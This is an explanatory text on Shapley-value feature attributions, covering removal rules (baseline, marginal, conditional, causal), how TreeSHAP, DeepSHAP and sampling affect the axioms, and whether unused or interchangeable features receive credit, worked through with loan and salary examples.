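In the first tree, if only the job is known, path-dependent removal follows the branch for people with jobs, 80% of whom own homes. This gives 1.8, the same as conditional removal. If only the home is known, it still averages over everyone at the first question, and half of them have jobs. This gives 1.0, the same as marginal removal. In the second tree the roles are reversed. Path-dependent removal mixes the two rules according to the order of the questions, and here that order determines which feature ranks first.

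Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023) constructed a pair of equivalent trees in *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* to show that this could happen in practice. Training algorithms choose each question by how well it separates the data, and the two trees were almost tied on the usual measures, so training could have produced either. Yet for at least 27% of the data points, the higher-scoring feature differed between the two trees. More training data would not help, because the path-dependent game does not in general converge to the marginal or the conditional one. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024) contains another pair of equivalent trees, in which the same feature gets scores of opposite sign.

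All these scores are exact Shapley values and satisfy every game-level axiom. The axioms do not rule out the problem because they apply to the game once it is built, and the tree's structure affects how the method builds it. When Sundararajan and Najmi asked what TreeSHAP assumed about the data, Scott Lundberg, its first author, replied that the features follow "the distribution generated by the tree". Filom and colleagues note that the SHAP software has since made the marginal version of TreeSHAP its default.

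DeepSHAP has a comparable weakness for neural networks because it applies the Shapley value layer by layer instead of to the whole network. Sundararajan and Najmi illustrate this with the product $x_1 x_2 x_3$, where all three features equal 1 and have a baseline of 0. If the network first multiplies $x_1$ by $x_2$, the method splits the credit equally between that product and $x_3$, then splits the product's half equally between $x_1$ and $x_2$. The three features get 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, in order. If the network first multiplies $x_2$ by $x_3$, they get 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Applying baseline removal to the whole function gives each feature 1/3.

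Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, tested DeepSHAP on an image network with weights set by hand, so they knew which pixels it used. The network counts pixels of certain colours, and every pixel in the coloured patches matters equally. DeepSHAP highlighted the right pixels but gave some positive scores and others negative ones, even among nearby pixels of similar colour. The experiment shows that the method's errors are not confined to toy formulas, though it doesn't isolate the layer-by-layer calculation as the cause.

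### What sampling does to the axioms

The scores discussed so far have all been exact. For models with many features, software has to estimate them, and the estimates may not satisfy all the axioms. Which axioms they satisfy depends on what the software samples.

A common approach is to estimate the credits from a sample of joining orders. With the baseline of neither job nor home, the job and the home each get 1 if the job joins first. If the home joins first, the job gets 2 and the home gets 0. Suppose the software draws ten orders and the job comes first in six. It then estimates 1.4 for the job and 0.6 for the home, instead of the exact 1.5 and 0.5. The estimates still add up to 2 because the credits do in every order. A null player would still get exactly zero. Linearity also holds if the software uses the same orders for every model.

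Symmetry holds only on average. Consider a model that gives one point to applicants who have both a job and a home, and none to anyone else. The feature added last gets the whole point, so with the same ten orders the job would get 0.4 and the home 0.6, even though the model treats them identically.

Software that samples coalitions separately for each feature can also violate the efficiency axiom. In the original scorecard, it might draw a contribution of 1 for the job and 0 for the home, which add up to only 1 of the applicant's 2 points.

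The reference data are usually a sample too. With 100 references, Merrick and Taly estimated a score of −10 for the time of day in the bicycle example, with a 95% confidence interval from −36 to 15. Using the full test set narrowed the interval to between 0 and 5.1. Filom and colleagues report that the software's documentation recommends 100 to 1,000 references. They point out that the expected squared error falls only in inverse proportion to the number of references. Halving the typical error therefore takes four times as many.

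Language models also add randomness because they normally sample each word, so they can answer the same prompt differently each time. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) studies how this affects Shapley scores for the parts of a prompt. In its experiments, the value of a coalition of parts is the similarity between the model's answer to those parts alone and its answer to the full prompt.

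Efficiency fails if the software requests a new answer each time it needs a coalition's value. In the exact calculation, each intermediate coalition's value is added in some features' scores and subtracted in others', so it cancels out of the total. Two separate answers to the same partial prompt generally have different values, so they don't fully cancel. Suppose a prompt has two parts, A and B, and A alone is worth 0.8 when the software calculates A's score but 0.7 when it calculates B's. Even if all other values agree, the total is off by 0.05.

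Naudot and colleagues classify symmetry and the null axiom as satisfied, but only in an "if observed" sense. For the null axiom, this means that a part gets zero if adding it never changes any measured value. When the model's answers are random, that condition will rarely hold, even for a part that has no influence on the model.

Their solution is to store one answer for each coalition and reuse it. This turns the random values into an ordinary game, so efficiency, symmetry and the null axiom all hold. But the stored values still depend on chance. Suppose B has no effect on how likely the model is to give any particular answer, and the stored values happen to be 0.2 for an empty prompt, 0.8 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.9 for both. The Shapley values are 0.6 for A and 0.1 for B. They add up to the correct total, but B's 0.1 is noise, and another run would give a different number. Averaging many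 answers per coalition reduces the noise but requires many more calls to the model.

Storing answers does not reduce the number of coalitions, so Naudot and colleagues also consider a shortcut that moves a window along the prompt, computes Shapley values for the parts inside the window while keeping everything outside it, and averages each part's scores over the windows that contain it. They conclude that this preserves the null axiom but violates efficiency and symmetry. For example, suppose a prompt has parts A, B and C, and its value is 1 if A and B are both present and 0 otherwise. In the window containing A and B, each gets 1/2. In the window containing B and C, A is always present, so B gets 1 and C gets 0. A then averages 0.5 and B averages 0.75, although they are symmetric, and the total is 1.25 instead of 1.

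### Different questions need different games

Many researchers see it as an advantage that the scores depend on the game. Merrick and Taly argue that people usually explain a surprising outcome by contrasting it with a normal one. A student who gets a B+ wants to know what separated her work from an A−, so the relevant references are the A− submissions, not the whole class.

In one example, a lending model rejected a high-income borrower with a predicted default risk of 0.28. When the borrower was compared with all applicants, credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each received an attribution of 0.00. When the borrower was compared only with accepted applicants, the attributions were 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. The first comparison alone would suggest that these features had nothing to do with the rejection.

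Sundararajan and Najmi make a similar case for baselines. A rejected applicant can get a diploma, but she can't change her age, so the bank could choose a baseline with the same age as hers. Age then gets a score of zero, and the scores cover only what she can change. *Shapley in Context* (2026) also chooses baseline removal, in its case to explain how language models interpret financial text, and defends the choice with additional axioms that express financial intuition.

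This is a good reply to the complaint that the methods disagree, because answers to different questions should differ. But accepting it means giving up the claim that the axioms lead to one correct explanation. It also doesn't justify path-dependent TreeSHAP, since an applicant has no reason to care which feature a tree splits on first. And it gives whoever chooses the baseline considerable power. A bank that compares every applicant with someone from the same postcode will always report that postcode contributed zero, however heavily its model relies on it.

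Sarpong and Commey regard dependence on the baseline as correct behaviour, provided that researchers state their baseline and don't present the result as the only possible one. They consider a Shapley value "underdetermined" if its author does not specify the value function. Their 2026 survey proposes a checklist of ten items that studies should report:

- **About the question:** the model and the output under explanation; what counts as a feature and how the study displays the scores; the baseline or reference distribution.
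- **About the method:** the value function; the path or the way of sampling coalitions; which axioms hold and which don't; the approximation error and any randomness.
- **About the evidence:** checks that the scores respond to changes in the model or data; measures of faithfulness and stability; known failure modes that apply.

The checklist is a proposal, not an established standard, and even one of its own examples omits a source of uncertainty. In that example, TreeSHAP scores for a credit-risk model are computed with 1,000 reference rows from the training data and reported as having "no sampling error" because the algorithm is exact. The algorithm is exact for those 1,000 rows, but a different 1,000 would give somewhat different scores. Merrick and Taly measured this uncertainty in the bicycle example.

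## The null axiom: why a feature the model never reads can get credit

The null axiom requires a score of zero for a player who never changes the worth of any coalition. It applies to the game rather than the model, and some removal rules let a feature affect the game even though the model doesn't use it. Under such a rule, the postcode can get a nonzero score even if the bank's model doesn't use it, so a nonzero score doesn't prove that the model uses a feature.

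### Three ways for a feature not to matter

A feature is *unused* if changing its value never changes the model's output, whatever the other features are. This depends only on the model.

A feature is *null* if adding it to a coalition never changes $v$. Whether a feature is null depends on the model, but also on the input, the behaviour being explained and the removal rule. The null axiom applies only to null features.

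A feature is *irrelevant* to a prediction if it is never needed to guarantee that prediction. In other words, whenever fixing a set of features at their current values makes the prediction certain, fixing the same set without this feature still makes it certain. Whether a feature is irrelevant depends on the model and the input, but not on any removal rule.

An unused feature is always irrelevant. Apart from that, the three properties can come apart:

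| Feature | Unused? | Null? | Irrelevant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A postcode that the model ignores but that correlates with income, under conditional removal | yes | no | yes |
| Age, in a model that approves everyone over 18 and nobody else, with a baseline of the applicant's own age | no | yes | no |
| A missing guarantor, in a model that approves anyone with a salary or a guarantor, for an applicant with a salary | no | usually not | yes |

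The second row repeats the earlier point that a bank can make a feature's score zero by its choice of baseline. The first and last rows are the subjects of two separate disputes about Shapley scores.

### Credit for an unused feature

Gevaert and Saeys illustrate the first row with a very simple model, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$. Suppose $x_1$ is an applicant's income and $x_2$ is the average wealth of her postcode. The two are jointly normal with correlation $\sigma$, and each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

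People in her postcode have an average income of $\sigma x_2$, so conditional removal gives the game

$$v(\varnothing) = 0, \quad v(\{1\}) = x_1, \quad v(\{2\}) = \sigma x_2, \quad v(\{1,2\}) = x_1.$$

Averaging each feature's two marginal contributions gives

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(x_1 - 0) + (x_1 - \sigma x_2)\big] = x_1 - \frac{\sigma x_2}{2},$$

$$\phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(\sigma x_2 - 0) + (x_1 - x_1)\big] = \frac{\sigma x_2}{2}.$$

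Consider an applicant with an average income in a wealthy postcode, so $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 1$, and let the correlation be 0.8. The model returns 0, which is also its average output, so there is no difference to explain. Yet the postcode scores 0.4 and income scores −0.4. Someone who knew only the postcode would raise their expected output from 0 to 0.8, and learning the applicant's income would bring it back down to 0. The postcode gets half of the rise, and income gets half of the fall.

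(Gevaert and Saeys's preprint prints the postcode's score at this point as $-\sigma/2$. That is a slip, because their own formula gives $+\sigma/2$. So does the general solution for two-feature linear models that Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, derives.)

The scores satisfy the null axiom. The postcode isn't a null player, because adding it to the empty coalition changes the worth from 0 to $\sigma x_2$. The axiom would apply only if the correlation were zero or the postcode were exactly average.

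Baseline and marginal removal always give an unused feature zero credit. They replace feature $i$'s value with one from a reference input to compute $v(S)$, and keep the applicant's own value to compute $v(S \cup \{i\})$. They treat the other features the same way in both cases, and the model ignores feature $i$, so the two results are equal. Feature $i$ is therefore null in the game, and the null axiom gives it zero. Gevaert and Saeys call this kind of guarantee the Functional Null axiom.

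The problem also arises with trained models. Sundararajan and Najmi studied a linear model of diabetes progression with ten available features. The fitting procedure gave seven of them a weight of exactly zero, so the model used only body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement. Conditional removal gave the seven unused features nonzero scores, whereas baseline removal gave them zero.

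The credit can also be large. In another of Sundararajan and Najmi's examples, the model is $y^2$ and never reads $x$. Nearly all the data have $x = 1$, with $y$ equal to 1 or 2 equally often, so the average output is about 2.5. One very rare input has $x = 5$ and $y = 5$, and its output is 25. Either value alone identifies that row, so conditional removal splits the difference of 22.5 equally and gives 11.25 to $x$. Sundararajan and Najmi worry that a company might remove a sensitive feature from its model, and a fairness auditor might then wrongly conclude from the scores that the model still uses it.

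Path-dependent TreeSHAP, the version for decision trees that needs no reference data, falls in between. A tree stores no information about features it never splits on, so those get zero. But a tree can split on a feature that doesn't affect its output, and that feature can get credit. Suppose a model gives one point for having a job and nothing for owning a home, and the population is the one from the scorecard example, where half the applicants have a job and 80% of homeowners do. If the tree splits only on the job, the home scores 0. If it splits on the home first, then on the job in both branches, its outputs are the same, but for an applicant with both, the expected output given only the home is 0.8 instead of 0.5, so the home scores 0.15.

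### The case against conditional removal

In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019), Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum argue that conditional removal is the wrong way to drop a feature. Their premise is that an attribution should describe how a model's output responds when its inputs change. They distinguish between observing a value and setting it. For example, observing that an applicant lives in a wealthy postcode is evidence about her income, but typing a wealthy postcode into the bank's software doesn't change the income field.

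Judea Pearl's theory of causation has a notation for this difference. $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X = x]$ is the average of $Y$ among cases where $X$ happens to equal $x$, and $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X = x)]$ is its average if someone sets $X$ to $x$. To apply this to a model, Janzing and colleagues separate a person's real characteristics from the entries in the software's input fields. Normally the two are equal. If someone overwrites some of the fields, the others keep their usual joint distribution, because nothing has happened to them. Therefore

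$$\mathbb{E}\big[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big],$$

where $Y$ is the model's output. The right-hand side is marginal removal. The derivation requires no knowledge of whether wealth affects where people live or the other way round. It uses only the fact that the input fields determine the output.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP using conditional removal and treated marginal removal as a convenient approximation. Janzing and colleagues consider marginal removal right and the original definition wrong. They wrote their paper partly to stop others from trying to improve SHAP with better estimates of the conditional averages.

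The derivation is sound, so a critic can dispute only the premise. Someone who wants to know what a feature reveals about the output, rather than what overwriting the feature would do, has no reason to accept that premise.

Rozenfeld makes the stronger claim that conditional removal treats correlation as causation. In the income example, suppose income affects where people live. A method that follows this causal order would always add income first, so the postcode would add nothing and score 0. If instead the postcode affected income, the postcode would go first and score $\sigma x_2$. The conditional score of $\sigma x_2/2$ is the average of the two. Rozenfeld concludes that conditional removal assumes causal effects in both directions, when there may be none in either, and that it is "fundamentally flawed".

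The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion depends on reading the score causally. The Shapley value averages over both orders in every two-player game. A person could use the conditional score to measure how much each fact shifts a reasonable guess about the output, without claiming that postcodes cause incomes. Rozenfeld's criticism does apply to the many users who read the scores as effects.

### The case for crediting unused features

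*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) calls this disagreement the indirect influence debate. For the other side, it cites Adler and colleagues (2018), who hold that one can measure the information in a feature by trying to predict it from the others.

The standard example is redlining, in which lenders refused loans in certain neighbourhoods and so excluded the racial groups who lived there. Suppose a model reads the postcode but not race. Marginal removal gives race a score of zero, which correctly describes the software but is of little use to someone investigating discrimination. Conditional removal gives race a nonzero score if race helps to predict the postcode, which can reveal that the postcode is acting as a proxy.

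The same score that leads to a false accusation against the company in Sundararajan and Najmi's example would be a useful warning here, but it doesn't by itself show which situation the investigator is in. In the income example, with a correlation of 0.8, the unused postcode scored 0.4 for the applicant at $(0, 1)$. The postcode gets exactly the same score for that applicant under a different model, $0.4x_2$, which uses only the postcode. To tell a proxy from direct use, an investigator would also need marginal scores or access to the model.

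Conditional removal also makes it unclear which features should be players. Under marginal removal, adding an unused feature to the game changes nobody's score, but under conditional removal it can. If income is the only player, the applicant's income scores 0. Adding the unused postcode changes this to −0.4, although the model and the applicant are the same. The bank could go on to add her phone model, her shopping habits and anything else that correlates with income. Kumar and colleagues object that two audits of the same model could disagree merely because their lists of features differ. (Exact copies of a feature make this worse, because they divide credit among themselves.)

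Their other, practical objection to conditional removal is that every coalition needs its own conditional distribution. This has become less of an obstacle for small tables. Olsen and Christensen use TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on more than 100 million artificial datasets, to estimate each conditional average without training a new model. It was the most accurate method in most of their tests, and in the others it was only slightly worse than the best and took a fraction of the time. They tested only problems small enough to evaluate every coalition, and their simulated data had eight features and so 256 coalitions.

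### Inputs that cannot exist

Marginal removal also has a weakness, because it can combine feature values that never occur together. In Rozenfeld's example, a model uses age and whether a person has a driving licence. To remove the licence feature for a child, the method draws values from the whole population, so it can end up running the model on a child with a licence. Kumar and colleagues describe a model with features $x_1$, $x_2$ and their product $x_3 = x_1x_2$. If the method keeps $x_1$ and $x_2$ but draws $x_3$ from other rows, $x_3$ will almost never equal $x_1x_2$.

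The training data contain no such inputs, so the model's outputs on them may be arbitrary, yet these outputs still affect the scores. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues therefore argued in 2020 for conditional removal, to keep Shapley explanations within the range of realistic data.

An example from Janzing and colleagues, with some changes, shows how much these answers can matter. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be two yes-or-no features that are always equal, each being 1 for half the population. The model returns 1 for $(1,1)$ and 0 for $(0,0)$, which are the only inputs that occur. The software must still return something for the impossible inputs. Call its output $a$ for $(1,0)$ and $b$ for $(0,1)$. For a person with $(1,1)$, marginal removal gives

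$$v(\varnothing) = \tfrac{1}{2}, \quad v(\{1\}) = \tfrac{1+a}{2}, \quad v(\{2\}) = \tfrac{1+b}{2}, \quad v(\{1,2\}) = 1,$$

and the scores are $\phi_1 = (1 + a - b)/4$ and $\phi_2 = (1 - a + b)/4$. Four models that treat every real person identically then get these scores:

| Output for $(1,0)$ | Output for $(0,1)$ | What the model does | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | reads only $x_1$ | 1/2 | 0 |
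| 0 | 1 | reads only $x_2$ | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 0 | requires both | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 0 | behaves oddly on impossible inputs | 1 | −1/2 |

A developer can choose $a$ and $b$ to produce any two scores that add up to 1/2. Conditional removal never evaluates the model on the impossible inputs, so it gives each feature 1/4 in all four models.

Suppose $x_1$ is a protected characteristic, such as ethnicity, and $x_2$ is a perfect proxy for it. If a lender replaces the first model with the second, every applicant gets the same decision, but the protected characteristic's score falls from 1/2 to 0. The zero is accurate in that the new model does not read the characteristic, but applicants cannot tell from it whether they are still being treated differently.

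Kumar and colleagues report that in 2020 Slack and colleagues exploited this weakness in an attack. They built models that discriminated on realistic inputs but behaved differently on the unrealistic ones that KernelSHAP, a widely used SHAP algorithm, creates. KernelSHAP's explanations then made the models look fair.

The first two rows of the table also show why better removal rules can't settle the debate. The two models have the same outputs on every input that can occur, so a method that uses only those outputs must give both models the same scores. If the method also gives unused features zero, both features must score 0, because the first model doesn't use $x_2$ and the second doesn't use $x_1$. But efficiency requires the two scores to add up to 1/2. A method that satisfies efficiency can therefore guarantee zero for unused features only if it also uses the model's outputs on impossible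 inputs.

Rozenfeld thinks marginal removal's problem is less serious than conditional removal's because it is practical: the data are sparse or the model extrapolates badly, and developers can often fix this at least partly. This is plausible for rare combinations. More data on young high earners, for example, would improve a model's predictions for them. But if two characteristics are always identical, no amount of data will include people for whom they differ.

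Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two rules a "catch-22" and see the problems with both as a reason to doubt Shapley-based explanations in general. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues propose choosing the rule according to its purpose. As Rozenfeld summarises it, marginal removal is appropriate for explaining a model, and conditional removal for exploring relationships in the data. Gevaert and Saeys also think that whether an unused feature should get credit depends on the use case.

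In the loan example, an auditor who asks whether the software reads the postcode should use marginal removal, though it may be more direct to inspect the software or change the postcode in a few test inputs. An investigator who asks what can be inferred about people's scores from their postcodes should use conditional removal. An applicant who wants to know what would happen if she moved can't find out from either rule.

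### Removal by causal effect

Besides changing the postcode field, moving might affect the applicant's job and, through it, her income. To include such effects, a method needs information about which features influence which others.

Heskes and colleagues took this approach in *Causal Shapley Values* (2020), which aims to explain a feature's total effect on a prediction and separates the direct part from the part that runs through other features. A related method, do-SHAP, defines the game as

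$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[Y \mid do(S = s)\big],$$

where the intervention now takes place in the world and not in the software's input fields. Setting a feature changes everything it influences but leaves its own causes alone. Janzing and colleagues use the same notation and arrive at marginal removal. The difference lies in what each method imagines changing, the applicant's life or the form she filled in.

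Parafita, Garriga and colleagues (2025), in *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference*, illustrate do-SHAP with a model of salaries. Age affects education, and both affect seniority. Salary depends directly only on education and seniority, so age is an unused feature. In their numerical version, every variable is 0 or 1, and the variables take the value 1 with these probabilities:

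- age: 0.25
- education: 0.25 + 0.5 × age
- seniority: 0.1 + 0.25 × age + 0.5 × education
- salary: 0.1 + 0.5 × education + 0.3 × seniority

Take 1 to mean older, highly educated, senior and well paid, and let the model return the probability of being well paid. For an employee who is older, highly educated and senior, the model returns 0.90, compared with an average of about 0.39. The exact scores are:

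| Removal rule | Age | Education | Seniority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| Conditional | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Causal (do-SHAP) | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.11 |

Marginal removal gives age no credit because changing the age field never changes the model's output. Causal removal gives it 0.14 because older people in this example are more likely to have the education and seniority that lead to high pay. Conditional removal also credits age, but it uses correlations between features without regard to which feature causes which. When it keeps only seniority, it treats the employee as probably highly educated, although promoting someone doesn't give them a degree. This is partly why seniority scores 0.19 under conditional removal and only 0.11 under causal removal.

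Parafita and colleagues prove that causal removal gives zero to any feature that does not cause the output, directly or through other features. An unused feature can still get credit for affecting a used one, as age does, but not for mere correlation. In the income example, the unused postcode scores 0 if income affects where people live, or if some third factor affects both. If the postcode affects income and nothing else connects them, it scores $\sigma x_2/2$, the same as under conditional removal. The data look identical in all these cases, so the score depends on what the analyst believes about the causes.

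This dependence is the method's main drawback. Parafita and colleagues assume that the analyst already has a correct diagram of which variables influence which, and they acknowledge that their results are sensitive to mistakes in it. For a demonstration on health data, they drew the diagram from "common sense" and warned readers not to rely on the medical conclusions. Their own contribution is a way to compute do-SHAP by training one causal model of the data and simulating every intervention with it. Earlier versions needed a separate formula, with its own fitted models, for each coalition. With 100 features and a sample of 1,000 orders of joining, explaining one prediction took about 21 minutes.

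They describe causal scores as more reliable than the alternatives because the scores reflect how the data came about. That is a good reason for a policymaker interested in the causes of high pay to prefer them, but the score of 0.14 would mislead an auditor who wants to know whether payroll software reads an employee's age. An anonymous referee of *Causal Shapley Values* raised a related question in a review published by the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2020). Other versions of SHAP hold features out to see how the model behaves without them, and the referee asked why it makes sense to intervene on the features that remain.

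### Features that a prediction does not need

The problems so far all come from correlation between features. Researchers in formal explainability, which uses logic to prove statements about individual predictions, have a different objection that applies even when the features are independent.

A set of features is *sufficient* for a prediction if fixing those features at their current values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is *minimal* if removing any feature from it makes it insufficient. A feature is *relevant* to the prediction if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and *irrelevant* otherwise.

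Suppose a bank approves anyone who has a salary or a guarantor. Let $x_1 = 1$ mean that the applicant has a salary and $x_2 = 1$ that she has a guarantor, so the model returns 1 unless both are 0. Suppose an applicant has a salary but no guarantor. Her salary alone guarantees approval, so $\{x_1\}$ is the only minimal sufficient set and the missing guarantor is irrelevant.

To compute Shapley values, let all four combinations be equally likely. The features are then independent, so marginal and conditional removal give the same game:

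$$v(\varnothing) = \tfrac{3}{4}, \quad v(\{1\}) = 1, \quad v(\{2\}) = \tfrac{1}{2}, \quad v(\{1,2\}) = 1.$$

The salary scores $\tfrac{1}{2}(\tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{2}) = \tfrac{3}{8}$. The missing guarantor scores $\tfrac{1}{2}(-\tfrac{1}{4} + 0) = -\tfrac{1}{8}$, as if it had counted against her.

The guarantor's score of −1/8 is the average of its scores in four comparisons, each with a single reference applicant. Three of those scores are zero. In the fourth comparison, the reference applicant has a guarantor but no salary. Removing the guarantor would lead to a rejection unless the salary had been added first, so the guarantor's score is −1/2. The −1/8 therefore comes from a change that would matter for that reference applicant but not for the applicant whose decision is being explained.

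The conflict can be more extreme. Suppose another model decides how many extra documents an applicant must supply. Existing customers always supply one. New customers supply none if they have a guarantor and four if they don't. An existing customer with a guarantor has to supply one document, and being an existing customer is enough to guarantee that. With all four combinations equally likely, the average is 1.5 documents, and the game is:

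| Features present | $v(S)$ |
|---|---|
| none | 1.5 |
| existing customer | 1 |
| guarantor | 0.5 |
| both | 1 |

Being an existing customer lowers the expected number of documents by 0.5 if it joins first and raises it by 0.5 if it joins second, so its average score is 0. The guarantor scores −0.5 and gets all the credit, even though being an existing customer settles the outcome alone. If the bank now asks new customers without a guarantor for six documents instead of four, this customer's scores become −0.25 for being an existing customer and −0.75 for the guarantor, although the rule for existing customers has not changed.

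Defenders of Shapley values can reply that the scores measure something different, the gap between a prediction and the average over all applicants. Someone who knows nothing about the loan applicant would put her chance of approval at 3/4, and learning only that she has no guarantor would lower it to 1/2. A negative score is a reasonable summary of that drop. Logical relevance is all or nothing, and can include features that hardly matter. For example, a model with twenty yes-or-no features might approve everyone with a salary unless the other nineteen features all equal 1. For an applicant with a salary and zeros everywhere else, each of the nineteen is relevant, because the salary and any one of those zeros together guarantee approval. Yet only one of the 524,288 combinations of the nineteen would have changed the decision.

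The reply is a fair defence of the mathematics, but a weaker defence of how people use the scores. An applicant who sees a negative score beside "no guarantor" may look for one, which would not help her application. Kumar and colleagues cite a study by Kaur and colleagues in which even many data scientists misunderstood what SHAP's output represents but still relied on it to decide whether a model was ready for use.

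### Corrected scores

One can make Shapley values respect logical relevance by changing the game and keeping the formula. The two examples suggest two different corrections.

In the documents example, much of the trouble comes from the sizes of the predictions for other applicants. One correction replaces each prediction with 1 if it matches the applicant's own and 0 if it doesn't. A coalition's worth is then the probability of getting the same prediction as she did. Only existing customers supply exactly one document, so the worth is 1/2 without the existing-customer feature and 1 with it. Being an existing customer scores 1/2 and the guarantor scores 0. These scores no longer depend on whether new customers supply four documents or six.

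This doesn't help in the loan example, where the predictions are already 0 or 1 and the applicant's prediction is 1. The game is therefore unchanged, and the missing guarantor still gets a score of −1/8.

A stricter correction makes a coalition worth 1 if it is a sufficient set and 0 otherwise. In the loan example, $v(\{1\}) = v(\{1,2\}) = 1$ and the other two coalitions are worth 0, so the salary scores 1 and the guarantor scores 0. Any irrelevant feature scores 0 under this correction. If a coalition is sufficient after an irrelevant feature joins, it contains a minimal sufficient set. That set excludes the irrelevant feature by definition, so the coalition was sufficient without it. The feature therefore never changes a coalition's worth, and the null axiom gives it zero.

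The stricter game doesn't measure how much a feature matters. For the model $x_1 + 0.001x_2$, guaranteeing the exact output takes both features, so each scores 1/2, even though the first has a thousand times the weight of the second. The correction therefore suits models that sort people into a few categories better than models that return a continuous number. It is also hard to compute, because it requires proving that no combination of the remaining values would change the prediction.

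Those combinations may include impossible ones, which brings back the debate about indirect influence. Suppose the model reads only $x_1$, and $x_2$ always equals $x_1$ in the population. If every conceivable input counts, $\{x_1\}$ is the only minimal sufficient set, and $x_2$ scores 0. If only inputs that can occur count, knowing $x_2$ also guarantees the output, so $\{x_2\}$ is a minimal sufficient set too, and $x_2$ gets half the credit even though the model never reads it.

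## The symmetry axiom: why interchangeable features can get different scores

The symmetry axiom requires equal scores for two players who add the same amount to every coalition that contains neither of them. Like the null axiom, it applies to the game and not to the model, so two features that the model treats alike can still get different scores.

### Symmetric players and interchangeable features

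Two features are *interchangeable* if swapping their values in any input leaves the model's output unchanged. This depends only on the model, but whether they are *symmetric players* also depends on the input and the removal rule.

Suppose a bank's model adds an applicant's years of on-time rent payments, $x_1$, to her years of on-time phone payments, $x_2$. The features are interchangeable. The applicant has two years of each, while the reference applicant has no years of rent payments and one year of phone payments. In a second model, phone payments count double. This time the applicant has two years of rent payments and one of phone payments, and the reference applicant has none of either. Baseline removal gives:

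| Model | Input | Baseline | $v$(none) | $v$(rent) | $v$(phone) | $v$(both) | Rent's score | Phone's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 + x_2$ | (2, 2) | (0, 1) | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| $x_1 + 2x_2$ | (2, 1) | (0, 0) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Features can be interchangeable without being symmetric players, and vice versa. In the first row, rent scores twice as much as phone, even though the two features are interchangeable and have equal values. In the second row, the features are not interchangeable, but they are symmetric players and get equal scores.

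Baseline removal gives interchangeable features equal scores if they have the same value in the input and the same value in the baseline. Whichever of the two is removed, the model then receives the same two values, and their order doesn't affect its output. Sundararajan and Najmi include both conditions in their version of the symmetry axiom. Gevaert and Saeys's Functional Symmetry axiom requires only equal input values, so baseline removal with unequal baseline values violates it.

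### When the features have different averages

Marginal removal has the same effect. Suppose a scorecard gives one point for a steady job and one for owning a home, with no interaction between them. Among past applicants, 90% have a job and 20% own a home, so the average score is 1.1. An applicant who has both scores 2, which is 0.9 above the average. Her job accounts for 0.1 of that difference and her home for 0.8.

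Sundararajan and Najmi gave an example of this kind and counted it as a failure of symmetry. The features in their example are independent, so correlation does not cause the unequal scores, and conditional removal gives the same scores.

For a model that adds two features, equal averages are enough to prevent this, but for other models they may not be. For example, suppose the model is $x_1^2 + x_2^2$ and the input is $(2, 2)$, and that in the data $x_1$ is always 1 while $x_2$ is 0 or 2 equally often. Both features average 1, but the average of $x_1^2$ is 1 and the average of $x_2^2$ is 2, so the scores are 3 and 2. Sundararajan and Najmi's general condition is that the reference distribution must be symmetric in the two features, which real data will seldom satisfy exactly.

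### A fault, or a correct report?

Janzing and colleagues reject the complaint. They think a value farther from its average should get a higher score because it contributes more to the output's departure from the output's average. If the model is a sum, a value exactly at its average contributes nothing to that departure.

This is right if the question is what sets the applicant apart from other people. Most applicants have a job, so hers hardly distinguishes her. But Sundararajan and Najmi worried that someone reading the scores would conclude that the model treats the two features differently, and the reply doesn't remove that risk. The applicant in the scorecard example would lose one point by losing either her job or her home, yet the home's score is eight times the job's.

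In a linear model, a feature's score under baseline or marginal removal is its weight multiplied by its distance from the reference value. Equal weights with unequal distances give unequal scores, as in the scorecard. Unequal weights can also give equal scores if the distances offset them, as in the second payment model. An auditor therefore can't tell from the scores whether the bank treats rent and phone payments alike. She could swap the two values in some test inputs and see whether the output changes.

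### Asymmetric Shapley values

In *Asymmetric Shapley values*, Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019) object to the symmetry axiom itself. They show that under conditional removal, two features are symmetric players when they carry the same information about the model's output, whatever other features are known. This typically happens when each feature determines the other. The axiom then divides the credit equally between them, even if one is known to cause the other.

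Their alternative keeps the other three axioms and uses a random-order value, which can weight some orders of joining more than others. They give equal weight to every order that respects the known causal relationships and zero to the rest. In the *distal* version, causes join before their effects, so a cause gets credit for everything it reveals about its effects. In the *proximate* version, effects join first, and a cause gets credit only for what it adds once they are known. The user doesn't need a full causal diagram. If she knows only that age precedes education, the method restricts the order of those two and leaves the others free.

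(Frye and colleagues describe these as the only rules that satisfy efficiency, linearity and the null axiom. That is slightly too strong. With two features, giving one order a weight of 2 and the other a weight of −1 also satisfies all three. Weber's classification rules them out with its condition on negative scores.)

Frye and colleagues tested the distal version on census data. A neural network predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 with 85% accuracy, compared with 76% for always predicting the more common class. They computed global scores, which divide the model's accuracy among the features. For these scores, they measured accuracy by drawing each answer at random from the predicted probabilities. They placed age, sex, native country and race before the eight remaining features, such as education, marital status and occupation.

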